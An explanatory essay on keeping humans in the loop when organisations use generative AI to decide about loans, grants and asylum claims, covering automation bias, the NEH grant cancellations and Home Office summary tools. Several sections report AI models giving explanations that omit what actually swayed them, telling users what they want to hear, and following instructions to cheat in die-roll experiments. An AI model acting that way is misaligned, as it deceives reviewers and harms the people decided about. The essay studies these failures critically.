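# Keeping a human in the loop when organisations decide with generative AI: the ethics and the evidence

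## What it means to keep a human in the loop, and why generative AI makes it harder

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve each output of an AI system before it takes effect. The arrangement has become important because organisations now use generative AI, which produces open-ended content such as text and images, in decisions about people's money, jobs and legal status. Many of these organisations say a person still makes the final decision.

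A bank receives a loan application. A language model, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, reads the file and drafts a letter that refuses the loan and gives reasons. A clerk reads the draft and clicks "approve", and the letter goes out. The clerk is the reviewer, the person who checks the AI's output. The bank is the decision maker, since it has the formal authority to lend or not, and the applicant is the decision subject. Nobody outside the bank can tell from the letter whether the clerk decided anything. She may have worked through the applicant's income and debts and agreed with the refusal, or she may have rubber-stamped it, which means approving an output without examining it.

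### In, on and over the loop

The clerk would be "on the loop" if the letters went out automatically while she watched a list of outgoing decisions and could stop any that looked wrong. A committee would be "over the loop" if it set the lending rules and reviewed the refusal rates every quarter, while nobody checked individual letters.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains that each position has drawbacks. Reviewers in the loop have the most control but are the slowest, and when the volume of cases rises they start to approve cases without properly checking them. People on the loop let the system run at full speed, but their vigilance fades and they tire of alerts. People over the loop can supervise any number of cases, but they learn late that the system has harmed somebody. The usual advice is to combine the three according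 to the stakes, so that small loans go through under monitoring while a clerk must approve anything above a certain sum. That works only if staff know who should take over a doubtful case.

The number of decisions a person has to review probably matters more than where she sits in the process. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical reviewer at a lender who checks about 300 proposals a day from an AI system that handles existing loans, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break. They also built an artificial log of 6,000 accounts and planted a fault in it: at the same level of risk, the system proposed a freeze, debt collection or similar action about 6 percentage points more often for accounts that it guessed belonged to women. A statistical test on the whole log found the fault. Even a careful reviewer who saw the proposals one at a time would have had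 little chance of finding it, because such a gap exists only across many cases. A person over the loop is therefore better placed to find some faults than a person in it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. The oldest is aviation and the control of industrial machinery, where the loop was a real circuit. Sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions to the moving parts, and the sensors picked up the result. Engineers could extend the circuit to include a person who monitored, operated or reprogrammed the machine. The human in this tradition is someone like a pilot, whose job is to notice trouble and prevent harm.

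In weapons policy, the emphasis was on human permission. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted weapons by whether a human must start the attack (in the loop), can only abort it (on the loop) or plays no part (out of the loop). Machine learning gave "human in the loop" a third sense, in which people label data or correct a model's outputs, and engineers use the labels and corrections to train the model further. This work improves the system, but the people doing it are not in a position to stop the system before it harms someone.

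The three senses have now merged. The bank may expect its clerk to spot errors, authorise a refusal and supply training data through her edits, and it may call all of this keeping a human in the loop.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" has become misleading because it confuses two kinds of loop. When a colleague keeps you "in the loop", you receive information and nobody expects you to act on it. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machine and change what it does next. A loan decision has no such return path. Information comes in from many places and a decision goes out to the applicant, but nothing routinely goes back to where it started. A clerk who sees the drafts can therefore be in the loop in the first sense, while the bank lets everyone assume that she is in it in the second. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing,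 by analogy with greenwashing, because mentioning a human makes a system look safe without explaining what the human does.

Wilson and colleagues are right about the metaphor, though a better word would not give the clerk more time. Their more useful argument is that anyone who claims a human is in the loop should be able to say what effect that person has and cite work that demonstrates it. Their own evidence is mixed. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to lose where the AI was better than the humans and to gain where it was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not follow, because a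 team can do worse than the machine alone and still do better than the same people did before they had it. The finding does undermine the assumption that adding a reviewer to a good system must improve it.

### Five reasons for wanting a person

Some people would want a human in the loop even if the human didn't improve the results. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, lists nine roles that such a person may play. Five moral reasons underlie most of these roles.

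The most obvious purpose of keeping a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It accused claimants and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, Crootof and colleagues report, 44 per cent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large, and the reviewers still missed many errors.

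A person can also use discretion in unusual cases. A program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that doctors can give the patient blood, and a doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness will set that estimate aside. The program has applied a rule that is good for most people to someone it does not fit, which is not a mistake in the ordinary sense. A loan clerk might likewise make an exception for an applicant whose income fell for one year while she nursed a parent. But a clerk who makes exceptions often will no longer treat like cases alike.

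Another reason to keep a human in the loop is to have someone answerable. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine contributes to a harm and nobody seems fairly to blame, and naming a human reviewer appears to close it. Crootof and colleagues accept that responsibility can rightly fall on a reviewer who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Elish and Hwang call a reviewer who lacks these a "liability sponge". Elish's better-known term is "moral crumple zone": as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a lender whose reviewer approves three hundred proposals a day remains accountable for all of them, and that the approvals are evidence that the lender designed the oversight badly.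 They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that delegates work to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little direction) and the employee who reviews the agent's proposals.

Respect for the decision subject is harder to define. The argument is that a machine which decides something serious about you reduces you to your data. A contributor to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can feel what a prison stay or the loss of benefits would mean. The strong form of the argument holds that the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, holds that the human shows respect by doing something, such as taking in the person's circumstances or letting them contest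 the outcome. The weaker form is more convincing, because it is hard to see what an applicant gains from a human clerk who clicks "approve" without opening the file.

The last reason is legitimacy. People can more easily accept an unwelcome decision, or more effectively challenge it, if somebody gives them reasons. Martin and Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. A human reviewer may therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if the reasons she gives are not the real ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they give the system unearned legitimacy.

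These reasons require different things of the reviewer, so an arrangement can serve one and fail another. As Crootof and colleagues point out, a reviewer must be able to change the result to correct errors. To justify a decision, she must understand how the system reached it, but she does not need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be there. Two banks could both truthfully say they keep a human in the loop while serving different purposes. At the first, a clerk phones every refused applicant, explains the letter and listens to the reply, but cannot overturn anything. Applicants get some respect, but every error stands. At the second, an analyst reworks each refusal from the original file and reverses the bad ones but never speaks to an applicant, so the bank catches errors without giving anyone a hearing.

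Organisations also have less noble reasons for keeping a human in the loop. They may want to protect jobs, to slow a system down or simply to show that they have done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans are in the loop just for show.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Even if the bank sincerely wants its clerk to catch errors, it has to deal with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In flight-simulation experiments that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, participants followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked their instruments less when the automation was there. Darapaneni and colleagues review this work and also describe an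 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

The bias is only a tendency. Judges in Kentucky, according to research by Stevenson in the same review, adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool at first but later drifted back to their old habits. Organisations can also use familiar remedies, such as making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, asking them to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, keeping the workload low enough for thought, and auditing a sample of approvals. All of these take time, and the organisation bought the system to save time.

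Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the problem may get worse as the machine improves. In the power stations, chemical plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. She has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Her knowledge fades too, because people retrieve most easily what they use often, and they build up understanding only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

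Bainbridge also cites evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the computer was installed because it makes the decisions better than the operator, yet the operator is expected to judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The final irony in the paper is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get almost no practice.

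Like the operator, the bank clerk rarely finds anything wrong, though she has a letter to read every minute or two instead of a motionless dial to watch. If 98 letters in a hundred are fine, she learns from experience that checking is rarely worth the effort. A tick-box marked "I have reviewed this letter" has the same weakness as the operator's log. The point about generations also applies. A clerk who has only ever approved drafts may not recognise a strange refusal that her predecessor, who spent ten years assessing loans herself, would have caught. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the use of AI is already eroding the abilities that oversight needs, and they cite studies that report weaker critical thinking and vigilance among heavy users. They acknowledge that much of this evidence is early, but it fits what Bainbridge would have predicted.

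### When the output is prose and not a score

Research on automation bias began with alarms, dials and scores. A conventional credit model gives the clerk a number, say a 12 per cent chance that the applicant will default. The bank can compare such numbers with what happened to past borrowers, so it knows how often the model errs and in which direction. The clerk can use information the model lacks, such as a letter from an employer, to decide whether the number makes sense, without having to check the calculation.

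In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this division of labour breaks down when the output is an analysis in fluent prose. A score is right or wrong by a standard fixed in advance, but no such standard exists for a written assessment, and two good assessments of the same applicant may differ in almost every sentence. An assessment may also contain only true statements and still mislead, because it leaves out the fact that mattered or gives too much weight to a minor one. Relins and Birks conclude that checking an analysis means redoing it. AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom provide a test of this claim.

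Language models also produce statements that are false or have no source, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same tone as everything else. The draft letter might mention a missed payment that appears nowhere in the applicant's file. A reviewer can catch this error by looking up the payment, if she has the file open and the time to search it. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts her to look.

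A clerk is less likely to check an AI's output when it is well written. Studies reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that users take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Relins and Birks suggest that text may even become more persuasive as it becomes less reliable. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments tested deliberate attempts to increase persuasion, so they do not show that an ordinary summary becomes less accurate as the writing improves. The safer conclusion is that the clerk cannot judge the quality of a decision from the quality of the writing, although she could do so to a small extent with a human colleague's work.

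### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The draft letter comes with reasons, and a sensible clerk will check them. Many language models also write out a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that precedes the answer, and a bank could show her that too. Researchers call such reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer, but it is often unfaithful.

The experiment closest to the bank's case comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They asked seven language models to decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. For each attribute that might sway a model, they produced two versions of every application that differed, as far as possible, only in that attribute. They measured the effect as the approval rate with the attribute minus the rate without it. Among the pairs in which the decision differed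 between the two versions, they counted how often the model cited the attribute as a reason. They classed an effect as an unverbalised bias if it was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of those pairs. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

In a test using 2,500 synthetic loan applications, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, it discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when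 it approved it.

A clerk who received either letter would find a sensible argument based on a real number from the file. She could detect the fault only by comparing the two letters, and she never sees the second one. The effects are modest, mostly between 3 and 5 points, and about a third of the biases that the method detected have confidence intervals that include zero. In many other combinations of model and attribute, the model's explanation did mention what had influenced its decision. The method also qualifies Relins and Birks's point about measurement, because a bank can still test a model for bias statistically when its prose ends in a yes or a no. But that test requires hundreds or thousands of altered applications, so a reviewer with a single application cannot run it.

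In other studies, researchers slip a clue to the answer into a question and check whether the model reports using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models built to reason at length disclosed the hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites tests by Young on twelve models whose weights are public, where faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. A bank therefore cannot assume that a bigger model explains its answers more faithfully.

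Some evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three such reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although those tests used only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. This is more reassuring for people who check hard technical work than for a loan clerk, because a model may well be able to accept or refuse an ordinary application without writing anything out first. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even reasoning the model needs may leave out part of what influenced it.

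People rationalise too. Crootof and colleagues note a long dispute over how far people invent the reasons they give after the fact, and a loan officer who disliked an applicant may sincerely talk about debt ratios. So the fair comparison is with a fallible officer. But the officer made the decision, and a manager or an applicant can ask her what would have changed her mind. A clerk who approved a model's draft letter can only repeat the reasons in it, unless she has worked through the file herself.

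## The US humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded. The NEH is a federal agency that pays for research and public education in subjects such as history and philosophy. Two officials from outside the agency chose most of the grants to cancel and used ChatGPT to help justify their choices. Scholars and scholarly associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled the cancellations unlawful.

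People took part at every step, so humans were in the loop in a loose sense. The ethical question is who is responsible when officials act on an AI's answers without examining them.

### How the officials chose the grants

The two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

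NEH staff had begun their own review before DOGE arrived. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), an American label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. Staff rated each grant the agency had made under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects. Meanwhile, Fox searched the grant descriptions for keywords such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

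Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in about 1,160 short grant descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to reply factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

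"Relate at all" sets a very low threshold. A human assistant given this instruction would probably have asked what counted, but ChatGPT answered without asking. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes" on the grounds that the industry had influenced municipal officials, which is a fair summary of the project but has no obvious connection to DEI. Another grant supported *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it dealt with gender-based violence and "overlooked histories". Two further projects involved discussions about veterans and war. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the one about Chinese American veterans and "No" for the one in West Texas, on the grounds that the Texan project "focuses on veterans".

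Fox copied these answers into spreadsheets alongside the staff's ratings, so that each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a "DEI Rationale". He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

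DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's signature, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency's email system. One version gave the agency's changed priorities and the president's agenda as the reasons and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar contesting the decision would have been arguing against the wrong reasons. The use of ChatGPT became known only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to.

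ChatGPT may have affected the outcome less than all this suggests. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under Biden. The court counted 1,057 that DOGE had marked as DEI, so roughly 400 grant holders lost their money without that label. Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 grants, on the day they first met, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. Fox said he used ChatGPT to find additional grants, but it probably supplied reasons for many cuts that he and Cavanaugh would have made anyway.

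### What was unlawful, and what the judge said about the AI

The court found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds, all of which would have applied even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and written every reason themselves, without AI. First, DOGE had no legal power over the grants, because Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair. Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the officials punished projects for the views they seemed to express and for their association with the previous administration. Third, the officials denied grant holders equal protection of the law by selecting grants because they concerned people of a particular race, religion or sex. The evidence for this third ground included a list of search terms that Fox wrote himself.

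More accurate answers would not have made the cancellations lawful either. McMahon ridiculed the worst answers, such as the claim that a whaling museum's exhibition was DEI, but she held that it did not matter whether the label was correct. The constitutional wrong is clearest in the case of the Holocaust documentary, where ChatGPT had picked up something that really was in the project. Checking an AI's outputs against a criterion does not help if the criterion itself is wrong. If a careful reviewer had taken the history of plastics off the list and left the documentary on it, the list would have looked more sensible but been just as unlawful.

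The government's main defence was that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced spending, according to the Associated Press report *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). Its lawyers also suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the request, set the criterion and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and then blames the chatbot.

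Fox's own testimony made the argument even harder to sustain, because it suggested that ChatGPT had not misled him. He said under oath that ChatGPT had classified the documentary correctly, because it focused on Jewish culture and the voices of women. When asked about a film on the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in 1873, he agreed that it was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

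The principle is that when officials adopt an AI's classifications in an official act, the classifications become their own. This gets around a problem with AI-written reasons, which may leave out what actually produced the answer, as the loan experiments described earlier showed. Nobody knows why ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the plastics book, but the government can be held to account without knowing, because Fox put ChatGPT's sentences in a column of reasons and acted on them. The sentences were also useful evidence against him. Two people skimming descriptions and deleting rows would have left much less evidence than hundreds of written rationales that mention race, religion or sex.

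The judge's remarks about how ChatGPT works are less well supported. She thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had supplied grounds for cancellation because it inferred that the officials wanted them. Language models do tend to tell users what they want to hear, but nobody tested whether that happened here, and the words "relate at all" could explain many of the answers on their own.

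The ruling also leaves open how carefully officials must check an AI's answers. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary and so breached the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to make reasoned decisions. That claim might have led the court to say what counts as an adequate review. McMahon did not decide it, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

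She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. ACLS told grant holders to keep applying for reinstatement, since the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. A higher court could still disagree with any part of the ruling, including its treatment of ChatGPT.

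### Was there a responsibility gap?

The government's argument about ChatGPT resembles a more respectable one in philosophy, made by Matthias (2004) in *The Responsibility Gap*. Matthias started from the ordinary view that a machine's operator is responsible for what it does if she knows roughly how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns does not meet these conditions, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict that. It seems unfair to blame either of them for something they could not foresee or prevent, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

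This only partly describes Fox's position. Neither he nor OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, could have predicted that it would count a book about plastics as DEI. But prediction matters most when a machine acts before anyone can see what it is going to do. ChatGPT only produced text, and Fox had all of it before the letters went out. A person can read 1,160 answers of that length in an afternoon.

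Fox's ignorance of the definition of DEI ChatGPT was using does not excuse him either, because he could easily have written one himself or asked ChatGPT for its definition. Ignorance normally excuses only people who are not to blame for it. A driver who sets off with a frosted windscreen, for example, is still to blame for hitting a cyclist he did not see.

Critics of Matthias suspect that many supposed responsibility gaps are evasions of this kind. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, had already listed blaming the computer among the habits that let people avoid answering for harm. She also listed the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can point to the others. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that no gap opens because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible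 enough to deal with new technology.

Tigard's position may be too strong. Officials could give an AI agent a lawful and precise rule, test it thoroughly, and let it close expired grants overnight. If it closed one live grant in ten thousand, for a reason nobody could have anticipated, a researcher might lose her job before anyone noticed. The agency should compensate her and somebody should explain what happened, but it is not obvious that any individual would deserve blame. So there may be cases where nobody is to blame, even though somebody still has a duty to explain and repair the harm. The NEH case is very different. The critics' suspicion is right about Fox and Cavanaugh, who chose the tool, gave it vague instructions and did not check its output carefully.

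### Who was in the moral crumple zone?

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone raises the opposite worry, that someone will be blamed unfairly. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, among other cases. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. In both cases, the people at the controls received much of the blame, although designers and managers had helped to put them in an impossible position.

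Fox and Cavanaugh are unlike the people in Elish's cases. A pilot works in a cockpit that other people designed, whereas Fox designed the procedure himself, including the wording of the question. The government's argument also reverses Elish's idea. In her cases the human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation, but here the government's lawyers tried to shift the blame from the humans to the technology. This was a weak defence, because ChatGPT cannot apologise, pay compensation or be dismissed, and a court can easily find out who typed the question.

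McDonald is a better candidate. The letters carried his name and email address, so an angry grant holder would naturally have blamed him. He did not know ChatGPT had been used, and DOGE overruled his objections to some of the cancellations. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf", meant to make it look as though the official with lawful authority had made the decision.

Even so, McDonald had choices that the pilots of flight 447 did not have. The American Folklore Society's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that he was the NEH's general counsel, its chief lawyer, as well as its acting chairman. He was therefore in a good position to know whose decision this legally was. Fox did press him, writing that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer McDonald to stay on its side, though Cavanaugh later admitted that there had been no such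 pressure from the White House. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but the judge did not believe him. It is unfair to blame him for choosing which grants to cancel, but fair to blame him for letting DOGE use his name when he could have refused.

McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were bad, which reviewers often fail to do because of automation bias. It may have helped that he did not know a machine had written them. His review made no difference, because he had no power to act on what he found. Fox and Cavanaugh had that power but, as far as the court could tell, never seriously checked. An organisation could still have said, truthfully, that the head of the agency saw the list and objected to parts of it before any letter went out.

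### Do people behave worse when they delegate to AI?

The vagueness of Fox's request raises the further possibility that an AI which accepts loose instructions tempts people to delegate things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in a series of experiments with several thousand participants. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn extra by lying.

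When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others instructed a machine to report for them. Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows a two, report a two", and about three quarters of them were honest. Some chose honest or dishonest example reports for the machine to learn from, and about half of that group were honest. The last group only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and between 12 and 16 per cent of them were honest. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

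A likely explanation is that people are uncomfortable writing down a lie. Someone who types "if the die shows a two, report a six" knows she is asking for a false report, but she can get much the same result by moving a dial towards profit, without ever spelling it out.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They did not consistently ask for more cheating from the model than from the person. However, the models usually obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, while most of the human agents refused. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task made the models obey less often, but usually did not stop them altogether. These experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

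The record does not really support seeing Fox's request as a version of the dial. He had already written an explicit list of search terms that included "gay" and "tribal", and he later defended the classifications under oath, so he does not seem to have needed a vague instruction to hide from himself what he was doing. Unlike the participants, who gained money from each lie, he did not stand to gain financially from each cancellation. There may have been a milder incentive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs said that Cavanaugh sent DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants.

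The finding about obedience is closer to what happened at the NEH. The agency's staff had reviewed many of the same grants and found no connection to DEI. If Fox had asked them to write a thousand one-line reasons for cancelling work on Roman law or old concert recordings, some would surely have asked why, and a few might have refused or told a journalist. Officials have usually needed many other people's cooperation to do something dubious on a large scale, and ChatGPT weakened that check by reducing the need for it.

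The experiments also suggest a modest remedy, which is to make people state their rule before the AI applies it. Requiring Fox to define DEI in writing would not have given DOGE any legal authority, and his definition might well have been as objectionable as his search terms. But McDonald would have had one definition to dispute instead of a thousand rationales whose author he did not know.

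## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools to help caseworkers decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, and the other answers questions about conditions in her country of origin. The caseworker is the human reviewer of the tools' output, and a wrong refusal can send the applicant back to the people she fled.

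Home Office caseworkers must read the whole file before they decide, so they look much more like a real human in the loop than Fox and Cavanaugh, who never read the grant applications they judged. But the department introduced the summaries to save reading time, and it is not obvious how caseworkers can spend less time on a transcript and still notice errors in its summary. If they can't, applicants have a strong claim to see the summaries themselves, and at present nobody tells them that the summaries exist.

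### What the tools do

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it into a short document so the caseworker can see what the claim is about. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on particular countries. Those notes already summarise other reports, so the tool produces summaries of summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It says they run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

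The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that both tools follow the "human in the loop" principle, by which it means that caseworkers cannot use either tool by itself to make a decision. This is a weaker safeguard than the phrase usually implies. The bank clerk described earlier has to approve the AI's letter before it goes out, but nobody has to approve the AI's summary before the caseworker reads it and starts to form a view of the claim. The principle ensures that a human makes the decision, but not that a human checks the summary. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove made much the same point in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, saying that the human may be deciding on the basis of a faulty summary.

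The Home Office calls the tools an "aid", which makes them sound minor. Relins and Birks warn against judging the stakes of a text by how routine it looks. In their example from policing, a supervisor may rely on a seemingly administrative incident summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety.

The law also makes asylum interviews unusually hard to summarise. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, describes a two-step decision. The caseworker first asks whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that would make her fear persecution, and whether she does fear it. If so, the caseworker asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted on her return. The courts require the caseworker to consider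 everything that could bear on the claim and to give it "the weight, great or little, due to it". Any summary has to leave out most of the interview, whoever writes it, so a model that writes one in effect gives some facts little weight before the caseworker has considered any of them.

### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024, in units that it chose because they were available.

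| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26, then 6 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

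The 23 minutes were 32 per cent of the time that caseworkers without the tool spent reviewing a transcript. Caseworkers recorded these times themselves. The Home Office left out the second survey on the summaries because so few people answered it, so the opinions it reports come from 26 people. Of these, 77 per cent said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

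Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read all of them and withdrew the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the ordinary way. Screening the summaries was right, because the applicants' claims were real, but it meant that the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would catch a bad summary themselves.

The same problem affects the finding that the tool did no harm. Quality assessors examined a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion whether or not the caseworker had used a summary, and they attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. This is reassuring only about summaries that an expert has already approved. The Home Office also interviewed caseworkers about whether they relied on the tool too much, and none thought that it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people don't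 reliably notice automation bias in themselves. It is also hard to see how a summary could tell a caseworker what a claim is about without at least potentially influencing her.

A better test would have been fairly easy to run, but the evaluation does not report one. The Home Office could have given caseworkers the withdrawn summaries of closed cases, along with the transcripts, and counted how many caseworkers found the faults. Because the cases were closed, no applicant would have been at risk.

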